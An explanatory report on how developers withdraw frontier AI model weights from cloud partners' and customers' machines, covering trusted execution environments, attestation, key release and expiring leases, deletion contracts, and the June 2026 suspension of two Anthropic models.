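# Withdrawing frontier AI model weights from other parties' hardware and verifying their deletion

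## Frontier weights on machines the developer does not control

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model on suitable hardware. Developers of closed models keep their weights secret and mostly sell access over the internet, so customers can use the model without receiving the file. But a developer sometimes places the weights on machines that belong to a cloud partner, a contractor or a customer. The operator is whoever controls those machines. The developer may later want the weights back because the contract has ended, it is retiring the model, or it suspects a theft.

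Withdrawal means everything the developer does to end the operator's ability to use the weights. The developer keeps its own copy and wants the operator to have none. A residual copy is one that survives withdrawal and is either readable or can be decrypted with a key that somebody can still obtain. Showing that no residual copy exists is much harder than stopping the model, which is fairly easy.

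### Why developers hand over the file

Cloud resale is one reason frontier weights sit on machines their developers do not control. Amazon Bedrock, which offers many developers' models to customers of Amazon's cloud, AWS, runs each developer's models in a dedicated AWS account. AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that the developers cannot enter these accounts. This protects customers' prompts, but it also prevents developers from logging in to check their own weights.

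Other customers will not send their data to anyone's cloud. Banks, hospitals and government agencies often want to run the model where they keep their data. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a reference architecture (a worked design for others to build from) for this case, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design adds that customers who use a model heavily prefer predictable costs to a metered bill. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers that customers can keep on their own premises, and that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems too.

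Some frontier weights are on machines that no outside company can reach over a network. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models after moving to a classified network. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong.

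Carrying model weights in a briefcase protects them only in transit. Once someone copies the file, the developer cannot recall the copy, which is identical to the original and runs without any contact with the developer. Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector who finds it in its proper place cannot tell from that how many copies exist.

In January 2024, a Mistral model that users called Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file was a quantised version of an older model, with the weights rounded to fewer digits to make it smaller. Even so, early testers found that it equalled or beat Mistral's strongest open model on most tests, according to The Decoder. By then strangers had copies on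 their own disks, and Mistral could not remove them through any action on the customer's account or contract.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A developer can deliver the weights encrypted and keep the key, but the model cannot run until the weights are decrypted. To produce an answer, the processor repeatedly multiplies the user's input by the weights, which requires their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, judges it too immature for models of this size. Readable weights therefore have to exist somewhere inside the operator's machine while the model runs. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read any part of memory and could save the weights to disk.

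A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to close that gap with a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The processor blocks access by the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and disables debugging tools that could otherwise observe the program. In NVIDIA's design, the TEE encloses a whole virtual machine, using isolation features built into AMD and Intel processors.

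Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, though, which are separate chips, so the protection has to cover the connection between the main processor and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one way to do this, in which the TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the transfer, and passes them to a second TEE on the GPU, which decrypts them in its own memory. NVIDIA's last three generations of data-centre GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin) support this kind of protection, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic also runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and that Google's had no such support at the time. A developer that runs one model on several clouds may therefore have strong hardware protection in one and rely mostly on a contract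 in another.

A remote developer needs attestation as well as isolation, to tell a real TEE from an ordinary server whose owner calls it one. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which firmware and software are running in the TEE. As the machine starts, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software it loads. The developer compares these hashes, called measurements, with the ones it expects. Altering the kernel, the drivers or the program that serves the model changes the measurements, and NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* ties the release of keys to them. Attestation is reliable only if the signing key never leaves the chip, since anyone who extracted it could forge attestations.

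### How the key reaches the weights

Key release combines the two ideas by having a service send the decryption key to a TEE only after checking the TEE's attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes roughly the following sequence.

1. The developer builds and signs the disk image for the virtual machine and encrypts the weights. It loads the key into a key-management service (KMS), together with a policy that states the conditions for releasing it.
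2. The operator configures the firmware, the host software and the GPU's confidential mode, then launches the virtual machine from the developer's image.
3. A verifier issues a fresh nonce, a number that it will use only once. Software inside the virtual machine gathers evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with the measurements of the image, and binds all of it to the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values and the policy. Unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a GPU in an unapproved state is enough for it to refuse.
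5. A key broker within the KMS confirms the identity of the requester and the verifier's result, and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The nonce prevents an operator from recording the evidence from an honest launch and replaying it later from a machine that has since been tampered with. The GPU evidence matters because a genuine TEE on the main processor would be of little use if it passed readable weights to an unprotected GPU.

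The operator may control the network between the virtual machine and the KMS, so the traffic between them also needs protection. In the design Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The KMS encrypts its reply with that key, so an operator who relays the traffic sees only ciphertext. Their paper also describes a common arrangement with two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts the data key. The TEE sends the wrapped data key to the KMS, which unwraps it and sends it back.

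NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* says the system must "fail closed" and withhold the key if any of the evidence does not match. The same chapter requires a record of every attestation and key release, so the developer can see when each machine received a key. But the check happens before the weights become readable, so disabling the key in the KMS afterwards does not by itself stop a model that has already loaded.

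The location of the KMS matters for withdrawal. In the flow above, NVIDIA has the developer load its keys into an "on-prem" KMS, which may be in the operator's own building. Other arrangements are possible, since NVIDIA's worked example uses products from the security company Fortanix, which can run the key service itself or supply it for customers to run. Under NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the developer controls the policy for the model's keys, while the customer controls the infrastructure and decides on availability. NVIDIA's *Conclusion* summarizes this as developer control of the encrypted model and its keys. With an on-premises KMS, the developer controls the rules for releasing keys but less clearly controls the machine that applies them. The developer can order the service to stop releasing a key, but the operator supplies the service's power and the network connection that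 carries the order.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three other places to put the KMS. The developer's account at the same cloud is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over that account can edit the policy and decrypt everything. Running the KMS on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer must build a secure key service and expose it to an outside network. The last option is to put the KMS inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. They read the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* as in effect requiring this for models that must withstand state-sponsored thieves. This option protects strongly against theft but complicates withdrawal, because the only key may then be on the operator's hardware, and the developer has to rely on code running there to destroy it.

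### What the design leaves out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the design's limits fairly openly. The design should stop an administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, an attacker from copying readable weights from a disk, and anyone from using ordinary debugging tools on the running model. Blocking these easy ways to steal weights is valuable because a partner with a reputation to lose is more likely to have a curious employee with administrator rights than a laboratory for taking chips apart.

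The exclusions include flaws in the software that serves the model, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, side channels and physical attack. A side channel lets an attacker work out secret data from timing, power use or patterns of memory access. Physical attack means tampering with the hardware, for instance by attaching a probe to the memory. NVIDIA's parallel design for software containers also puts most physical attacks out of scope, and NVIDIA advises keeping the machines in physically secure data centres.

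That advice helps against intruders, but much less when the developer distrusts the operator, which holds the keys to the data centre and may have the servers to itself for years. RAND's recommendations for the most dangerous models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic report them, go further than NVIDIA's design and require the TEE to include protection against physical attacks. A developer that relies on NVIDIA's design is assuming that the operator will not open the server case, and that assumption is weakest when the developer suspects the operator of theft.

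The developer must also trust the operator to keep the machine available. The operator can switch it off, cut the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine, and NVIDIA does not try to prevent any of this. A server without power leaks nothing, but an operator who cuts the network during a withdrawal can keep the developer's shutdown order from arriving.

### Three goals behind the word "deletion"

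A contract might require the operator to "delete the model" at the end of the term. The phrase can mean any of three things, and a method that achieves one may not help achieve the others.

The most modest goal is to stop the model from running, which the operator can do by turning off the machine. But the model can soon be running again if the encrypted file is still on the disk and the KMS will still release the key.

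A developer usually also wants the stored copies to become unreadable. Someone can overwrite the files or destroy the key needed to decrypt them. Destroying the key is attractive when the weights are delivered encrypted, because one small key may protect many large files, but it works only on copies encrypted with that key. NVIDIA allows the virtual machine to write weights to its own encrypted storage where the policy permits, and a copy there could well depend on a different key. The virtual machine may also contain temporary readable files, which it cleans up at shutdown, though a sudden power cut could presumably interrupt the cleanup.

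The third goal, that the developer, an auditor or a court can show that no residual copy exists, is the hardest to meet. It requires accounting for every place the weights could have gone, including backup tapes and laptops the contract never mentioned. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to the time when the model is running, and warn that insecure backups may completely undermine the secrecy of the weights. An operator who conscientiously wipes everything has met the first two goals, but may still have no proof to give the developer that no copy remains.

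### An illustrative deployment

In a hypothetical but realistically sized case, a developer places a 1 TB model on four of an operator's servers, each with 1.5 TB of GPU memory, 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of flash storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and a trillion weights at one byte each fill 1 TB. The servers in this example are somewhat larger than the one on which NVIDIA validated its design, which has eight GPUs with about 0.8 TB of memory in total and 1.5 TB of main memory.

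Suppose also that each server runs its own copy of the model and keeps its own encrypted file.

| | Each server | All four | Weights there in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1.5 TB | 6 TB | One readable copy per server |
| Main memory | 2 TB | 8 TB | Readable weights inside the TEE, at least during loading |
| Flash storage | 30 TB | 120 TB | One encrypted copy per server |

The developer thus knows of eight full copies, four readable and four encrypted, not counting whatever is left in main memory. The four encrypted files take up 4 TB of flash, and the other 116 TB could hold the operating systems, the customer's data and dozens more copies of the model. Those copies could also be moved off the four servers. NVIDIA's validated machine has a network adapter with 200-gigabit ports, and one port at full speed could send the whole 1 TB file out of the building in 40 seconds.

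## Choosing the response: contract end, model retirement or suspected theft

A developer that withdraws its weights too slowly may give a thief time to copy them, but rushing may erase evidence of a theft or cut off a hospital while it is using the model. The best order of steps depends mainly on how much time the developer has and how much it can rely on the operator's help.

| Occasion | What the developer wants | Time | Help from the operator | First step |
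|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract end | No usable copy left with the operator | Weeks or months | Usually good | List every copy and key |
| Model retirement | The same, while keeping its own copy | Months | Usually good, though some users will resist | Check that the developer's own copy still works |
| Suspected theft | No further copying, and a record of what happened | Minutes or hours | Unknown | Stop key release |

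### At the end of a contract

When a contract ends, both sides know the date in advance, and the operator usually has little reason to hide a copy, since it may want a good reference or a contract for the next model. But it also has little reason to spend a week searching old backups for forgotten copies. The developer can give it one by withholding a final payment, or access to the next model, until the search is finished.

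The two companies can start by listing every copy they know of and every key that opens one. In the four-server example, that list has eight full copies, not counting any backups. Users then need time to move to another model, which can be slow for an organisation that relies on the old one, as in the Pentagon's phase-out of Anthropic's models.

Next, the developer stops releasing the key to newly started machines. It can test this by asking the operator to try a launch and checking that the KMS refuses. The four models already running will carry on. Code inside the TEE may be the only software on those servers that the developer trusts to erase anything, and it can do so only while it is running. If the servers shut down first, the developer has to rely on the operator's staff and tools. The trusted code should therefore finish erasing and report before the machines shut down. After that,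 the developer can permanently destroy the keys, and the operator can wipe the disks and sign for the work.

### When the developer retires a model

Developers retire old models largely because of the cost of serving them. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's explanation that this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Storing a model is much cheaper because an archived copy needs disk space but no GPUs.

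A developer can therefore keep a model that it no longer offers. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point.

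Retirement in this sense ends access for operators and their users, but the developer still has the model. The weights remain worth keeping secret, so a copy on a former partner's disk could matter years later. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was also an older one, and strangers were still eager to run it.

If the developer is keeping an archive, it should also decrypt that copy before any deletion, compare its hash with that of the released version, and run the model to make sure it works. It should check that the archive has its own key. If the same key protects the operators' files, destroying it to make those files unreadable would lock the developer out of the archive as well.

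Model retirement normally leaves plenty of time to withdraw the weights. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives an end-of-life date no earlier than June 9, 2027, a year after the model's launch, with a "legacy" period of at least six months. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, follows Anthropic's retirement schedule, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. If clouds retire a model on different dates, the developer has to keep releasing keys to the operators still running it after others have wiped their disks, which is easier if each operator has a separate key.

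Most resistance will probably come from users. Anthropic acknowledges that some people value a particular model and that researchers can no longer compare it with later ones once it is retired. An operator with such customers may ask for an extension, and the developer can grant one without much risk as long as the key service still works and the new end date is in writing.

### After a suspected theft

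Suspicion might start with a file on a message board, a key release that nobody can explain, or a burst of traffic leaving the data centre at night. At that point the developer does not know whether an outsider broke in, an employee copied the file, or the operator's managers ordered the copying. It should start with what it can do alone, and leave anything irreversible until later. A reasonable order is:

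1. Stop key release to every machine that could hold the affected weights, including machines that look normal.
2. Save the KMS's records of attestations and key releases somewhere the operator cannot edit them.
3. Ask the operator to disconnect the suspect machines from outside networks, and end the running sessions if the danger of more copying outweighs the loss of evidence in memory.
4. Have an independent investigator copy the disks and the operator's logs.
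5. Replace any keys and passwords that the intruder could have seen.
6. Wipe the machines once the investigator has what the case needs.

Stopping key release comes first because it is quick and the developer can undo it if the alarm is false. It prevents a thief who has only the encrypted file from getting the key through the normal route. But it does not remove the four readable copies in GPU memory, so the developer soon has to decide about the running sessions too. It also cannot recall weights that someone has already copied in readable form.

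Ordering an immediate wipe could help an operator that has stolen the weights. The operator could obey the order fully, erasing the traces of the copying along with everything else, and keep the copy it had already moved to another building. The developer would then have a weaker case in court. Once a lawsuit looks likely, both companies may also have a legal duty to keep relevant records.

The TEE that protects the weights also makes a suspected theft harder to investigate. Investigators often copy a suspect computer's memory, but a copy taken from outside the TEE should contain nothing readable. They therefore depend more on logs, which many companies delete on a schedule. Anthropic's customer guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* recommends keeping activity logs for at least 30 days. If an operator kept its own logs for only 30 days and a theft was discovered after six weeks,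 the record of the first night would be gone.

The evidence can also be a leftover copy of the weights. A complete image of a server's disk includes any weights stored there, and someone could run the model from the image if the weights are readable or a key for them still exists. The developer should add the image to its list of copies and have someone other than the operator hold it, encrypted with a new key. Someone must also remember to destroy the image when the case ends, which may be years later.

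### What the contract can require

A return-or-destroy clause requires a company that has received confidential material to give it back or destroy it when the agreement ends, or sooner if the owner asks. Returning the material works for paper documents, but an operator that returns model weights sends a copy and keeps the original, so the duty to destroy is the part that matters for weights.

Developers rarely publish their contracts for closed weights, but licences for downloadable models give some idea of the wording. Meta's Llama 3 licence (2024) allows Meta to terminate the agreement if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete and stop using the "Llama Materials". Mistral's research licence, from the same year, goes slightly further by requiring the user to permanently delete every copy of the models and their derivatives, which would include versions the user has trained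 further. Neither licence requires proof of deletion. This is reasonable, because one user's deletion protects no secret when thousands of other people can download the same files.

A contract for secret weights needs more detail, including terms on quantised and retrained versions, copies held by subcontractors, any keys the operator holds, and backups. Many confidentiality agreements let the recipient keep automatic backups until they expire in the normal way, along with anything the law requires it to keep. Under either exception, an operator could keep a copy of the weights without breaking the contract. The developer can try to remove the backup exception or, if the operator refuses, require that any weights in backups be encrypted with a key the developer can destroy.

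The usual paperwork is a certificate of destruction, a signed statement that the operator or a disposal company has destroyed certain material. A useful certificate identifies the version of the model, the serial numbers of the drives, the method and date of destruction, and the person who did the work. It also lists anything the operator has kept, such as a backup tape that it cannot erase yet. Even a detailed certificate covers only the copies that the signer knows about, and checking it against other records is a separate job. Its main value is that a named person takes responsibility for the statement, which may give the developer a stronger legal claim if it is false.

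If the operator breaches its duties, the developer can usually terminate the agreement, stop releasing keys and sue for damages. It can ask a court to order the operator to stop using the weights and delete them. If the contract includes a right of audit, the developer can send someone to check compliance. US trade secret law also allows a court, in extraordinary circumstances, to order a seizure without warning the operator, which might matter if the developer expects the operator to move the drives.

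None of this makes a leaked file secret again. A court order binds the operator and people acting with it, but not strangers who have already downloaded the weights. Damages may not cover the loss, because many contracts cap each side's liability and a frontier model may be worth more than the operator could pay. The developer also has to show that the leak came from this operator rather than from another partner or the developer's own staff, which is a good reason to save the key-release records.

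### The government order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic was ordered to withdraw two new models within hours, for a reason other than contract end, retirement or theft. The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had been released on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

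On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either model. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that it included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. It received the directive on Friday afternoon and announced the same day that the models were offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

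Anthropic could not do this alone on Bedrock, where its staff have no access to the machines. It asked AWS to "revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. AWS's notice appeared at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS did not explain in the notice how it carried out Anthropic's request. It could have rejected users' requests while leaving the model loaded, shut the model down, or shut it down and deleted files. Users would have seen much the same thing in each case.

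Switching Fable 5 off was probably simpler on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic runs the service there itself and offers Fable 5 only from its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* indicates that the earlier preview version worked the same way, so Anthropic could presumably switch the model off without Microsoft's help. Google's method is less clear. A Google Cloud forum post said only that Fable 5 would be "returning soon".

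Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products also had to react. GitHub (2026) suspended the model across its Copilot coding assistant on June 12. At the software company GitLab, users who chose Fable 5 got errors until engineers removed the model from the company's services, according to GitLab's incident log *Duo* (2026). Neither step is evidence of where the weights were, since a company can remove a model from its product without ever having held the weights.

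An order like this could require more of a developer whose weights are on an operator's own machines. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting a foreign national use a model counts as "releasing" it under the export rules. Regulators have traditionally applied that word only to handing over the technology itself, such as source code, and have treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay's argument excludes employees who work directly with the weights, whose position is different. An operator's administrators might also be in that position if they could read the weight file, and cutting off users would not remove the administrators' access.

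On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed listed organisations to receive Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Because the classifier is separate from Fable 5, Anthropic could deploy it without a new version of the model's weights.

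*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, found that Fable 5 was answering requests on Bedrock again by 2:50 a.m. Eastern time on July 1. AWS listed the model as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension. One would expect such a quick return if AWS had blocked access and kept the files, though AWS could also have deleted its copies and quickly received new ones. Still, nothing about the suspension is evidence of deletion, and Anthropic and AWS both described it as a matter of access.

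Even an error message that the model was gone would have been weak evidence. During the July 1 test, one of Bedrock's two interfaces in northern Virginia returned an error that Fable 5 "does not exist", while the other returned an answer from the model.

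## Setting keys to expire

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from Bedrock in June 2026, it had to send AWS a request and rely on AWS to act on it. Under a lease, by contrast, the model stops unless the developer keeps renewing its permission to run. A lease helps most against an operator that cuts the network to block a shutdown order, because this also blocks the next renewal and the lease expires.

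Leases are a standard tool in systems that spread work over many computers. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) defines a lease as permission that the owner of a shared resource (the granter) gives a holder to use the resource for a certain period. Until the period ends, the holder can use the resource without asking again. For model weights, the granter is the KMS, the holder is the TEE, and the resource is the key.

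NVIDIA's design requires fresh evidence before the KMS releases a key, but it does not require a lease that must be renewed while the model is running. A developer that wants keys to expire has to add leases to both the KMS and the software that serves the model.

### From key release to expiry

A lease adds a time limit to the key-release sequence. With a one-hour lease, it could work like this:

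1. Code in the TEE notes the time on its own clock and asks the KMS for the key, sending an attestation that includes a fresh nonce.
2. The KMS checks the attestation, records the lease, and sends the key with a limit of 3,600 seconds.
3. The TEE decrypts the weights and starts serving the model. Before each request, the code checks how much time is left.
4. Well before the hour is up, the TEE sends a new attestation with a new nonce. If the KMS approves, the TEE starts counting a new hour from the moment it asked.
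5. If the hour ends without a renewal, the code stops accepting requests, erases the key, and overwrites the weights in GPU memory and main memory.

An expiry time has no effect on the key or the weights until approved code checks it against the clock and acts on it. The developer therefore has to write that code, test it and include it in the measured image, so that attestation can show that the right version is running. The code must erase the weights as well as the key, since a model that has already loaded can keep running without the key. If the virtual machine has saved weights to its own encrypted storage, the code must also erase any key that decrypts them.

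Trach and colleagues consider a lease correct only if the granter's lease period covers the whole of the holder's. Otherwise the KMS could list a lease as finished while the model was still running. If the TEE counts its lease from the time it sends the request, the lease meets this condition even if the operator delays messages. Suppose the TEE requests a one-hour lease at 12:00:00 and the KMS approves it at 12:00:05. The TEE will stop at 13:00:00, five seconds before the lease ends in the KMS's records. If the operator holds back the reply until 12:40, the TEE has only 20 minutes left. This assumes that the two clocks run at the same speed.

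### The operator's influence over the clock

The TEE times the lease on a machine that the operator controls. To keep the model running after the lease ends, the operator needs the TEE's clock to run slowly or jump back. *TriHaRd* (2025), a design for a TEE time service, assumes an attacker who controls the operating system and possibly the hypervisor. This attacker can pause programs and delay or drop their messages, but cannot forge messages from the TEE. The attacker also wants the time service to stay available, as would an operator who hoped to keep using the model.

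Asking a trusted time server over the network does not solve the problem. *SoK* (2025), a review of how far digital clocks can be trusted, points out that a TEE has no direct access to the network card. Its messages pass through an external driver, which can hold them for any length of time. A signed message giving the time as 14:00 proves that it is at least 14:00, but it could already be 15:00 if the driver held the message for an hour.

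A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip in many servers, has the same weakness. The operating system cannot change the TPM's clock, but it relays the clock readings to the code and can delay one until after the lease has ended. Trach and colleagues add that a signed reading takes between 50 and 600 milliseconds, which is slow if the code needs one for every request.

Several machines can also check one another's clocks. According to *COoL-TEE* (2025), the Triad protocol does this with TEEs in the same data centre, and uses a remote time authority during setup or when all the TEEs lose track of time at once. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) found that an attacker who controls one machine's operating system can change the speed of its TEE's clock. If that clock runs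 fast, honest machines may set their own clocks far ahead to match it, then pass the error on to others.

If the clock in the TEE that holds the weights runs fast, the lease ends early and customers lose service, which is mostly a nuisance. A fast clock in the KMS is dangerous, because the records would show that a lease had ended while the TEE was still using it. This is another reason for a developer to be wary of a KMS in the operator's building.

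Trach and colleagues built T-LEASE for Intel SGX, a kind of TEE that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. T-LEASE directly reads the processor's time-stamp counter, which counts clock ticks. An attacker has to interrupt the protected code to tamper with the counter, so T-LEASE detects each interruption and checks the counter afterwards. It also times a series of processor instructions whose speed the attacker cannot change, and stops if the result is outside the expected range. These checks slowed programs by at most 5% in most tests.

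### What current processors protect

The processors in NVIDIA's design have since gained some of this protection in hardware. On Intel's TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines, the counter can only move forward. Shutemov writes in a change to the Linux kernel that the TDX architecture guarantees a reliable counter. The hypervisor chooses the counter's frequency when it creates the virtual machine, and the count starts from zero.

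AMD's equivalent is an added feature called Secure TSC. Dadhania (2023) explains in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* that without this feature, the hypervisor can set both the speed and the offset of the counter that a virtual machine reads. Dadhania says the feature stops a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or absurdly fast. The developer should build its image to refuse to start on an AMD server that lacks Secure TSC. On either make of processor, the image should also ignore any clock that the hypervisor offers, because Linux might otherwise use it.

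A protected counter measures the time since the virtual machine started but does not give the date. The lease therefore has to be a length of time, such as 3,600 seconds, unless the TEE can get the date from a trusted source. The developer can check the counter's speed by having the TEE report its reading at every renewal. A counter that loses 1% would be 36 seconds behind after an hour and more than 14 minutes behind after a day. Message delays make a single comparison imprecise, but a steady loss should become obvious over many renewals.

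Pausing is harder to deal with. If the operator pauses the virtual machine just before the lease ends, the code that should erase the weights cannot run, and the model cannot answer requests. If the counter has kept running, the code should detect that the lease is over when the machine resumes. During the pause, however, the readable weights stay in protected memory for as long as the operator leaves the power on. An operator might do this to gain time for a physical attack or to wait for someone to discover a flaw in the TEE. Expiry can therefore limit how long the operator uses the model, but it does not guarantee when the weights will be erased.

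### Restarts, old saved states and extra machines

A power cut during a network fault would leave a server with no key and no way to request one. To avoid this, a developer might let the TEE save its key and lease to an encrypted disk so that it can restart without a network connection, but this makes rollback possible.

Suppose the operator copies the disk on Monday, when the lease has six hours left, and puts the copy back on Friday, after the lease has ended. The operator cannot read or edit the saved lease, but Monday's file is genuine, so it decrypts correctly and still gives the TEE six hours. Intel's counter makes a careless design even easier to cheat. If the file sets the lease to end when the counter reaches 3,600 seconds, every restart resets the counter to zero and gives the TEE another full hour.

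A second kind of counter, which only goes up and which nobody can reset, prevents this. The TPM can hold such a counter. The TEE adds one to it each time the lease changes and writes the new number into the saved file. If Monday's file contains 41 and the counter has reached 45 by Friday, the code refuses to use the file.

This counter shows that the file is the latest one, but not how long the server was off. An operator with six hours left could switch the server off for a month and then use the six hours. The code can at least stop the operator from using the same hour twice by deducting each block of time before it starts, so that cutting the power loses the rest of the block. The lease then limits total running time instead of ending on a fixed date.

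A simpler design saves neither the key nor the lease, and requires a new key release after every restart. The KMS then keeps the only lasting record, so an old disk can't be used to revive a lease. But if the KMS is on the operator's premises, someone could restore its database to a point before the developer told it to stop releasing the key. To prevent this, the KMS would also need a counter, or would have to check with the developer before starting up again.

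The operator could also start extra machines from the same image. TEEs do not prevent this by themselves. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases to control how many instances of a program run, along with a way of detecting rollback. In the four-server example, the KMS would issue four leases and refuse a fifth request, even from a genuine TEE running the approved image. If a server crashes, its replacement may have to wait until the old lease ends, because the KMS cannot tell a crashed server from one that the operator has disconnected.

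### How long withdrawal can take

Once the developer stops renewing, the longest that the model can keep running is:

Worst-case delay = time left on the lease + clock error + shutdown time

The time left is longest, at almost the full lease, if the TEE renewed just before the developer's decision. Clock error is the extra time the operator gains if the TEE's clock runs slowly. Shutdown time covers finishing or cutting off current answers and overwriting the memory. The formula assumes the virtual machine keeps running, since a pause can delay the erasure indefinitely.

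For the four servers, suppose the clock can lose 1% of the lease and shutdown takes five minutes, both deliberately generous figures. The last two columns give the longest network fault the service is sure to survive, depending on how often the TEE renews.

| Lease | Worst-case delay | Fault survived, renewing halfway through | Fault survived, renewing every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
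| 1 day | 24 hours 19 minutes | 12 hours | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 days 7 hours | 15 days | Almost 30 days |

Renewing often makes the service more reliable without increasing the worst-case delay. It raises the typical delay, because the lease nearly always has almost all of its time left when the developer decides to stop. Attesting every ten minutes also gives the developer an early warning if a server's software changes or its clock drifts.

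A one-hour lease limits the operator most tightly but is the riskiest for customers. A hospital would lose the model during a network fault of an hour or so, and a failure in the developer's KMS could cut off every customer at about the same time. Recovery also takes time, because each server has to attest again and reload the weights. Reading 1 TB from flash at 5 GB per second takes over three minutes, not counting decryption.

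A one-day lease lets the service survive most network faults, but waiting up to a day for the keys to expire may be too long in an emergency. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on the day it received the government's order, and a one-day lease alone could have missed that deadline. A thirty-day lease suits a site that is hard to reach. On a classified network like Venado's, someone might have to carry the TEE's attestation out of the building and bring the renewal back, which would be impractical every hour.

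Lease length matters little when a contract ends on a known date, because the KMS can shorten the last lease to finish that day. It matters much more after a suspected theft, but even a one-hour lease gives a thief enough time to send a readable copy out of the building many times. For an ordinary commercial customer, a one-day lease with frequent renewals seems a reasonable compromise, provided the developer can also end a session early through revocation.

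The encrypted files stay on the disks after a lease expires, so the developer also has to stop releasing the key and eventually destroy every copy of it.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that includes this kind of renewal. The WCM consists of a specification, a Python software kit and 91 tests, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). OPAQUE calls it a developer preview, meaning that programmers can try it but should expect changes.

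The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements of the serving software. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. If the operator were also the custodian, the developer would face the same problem as with any KMS on the operator's premises.

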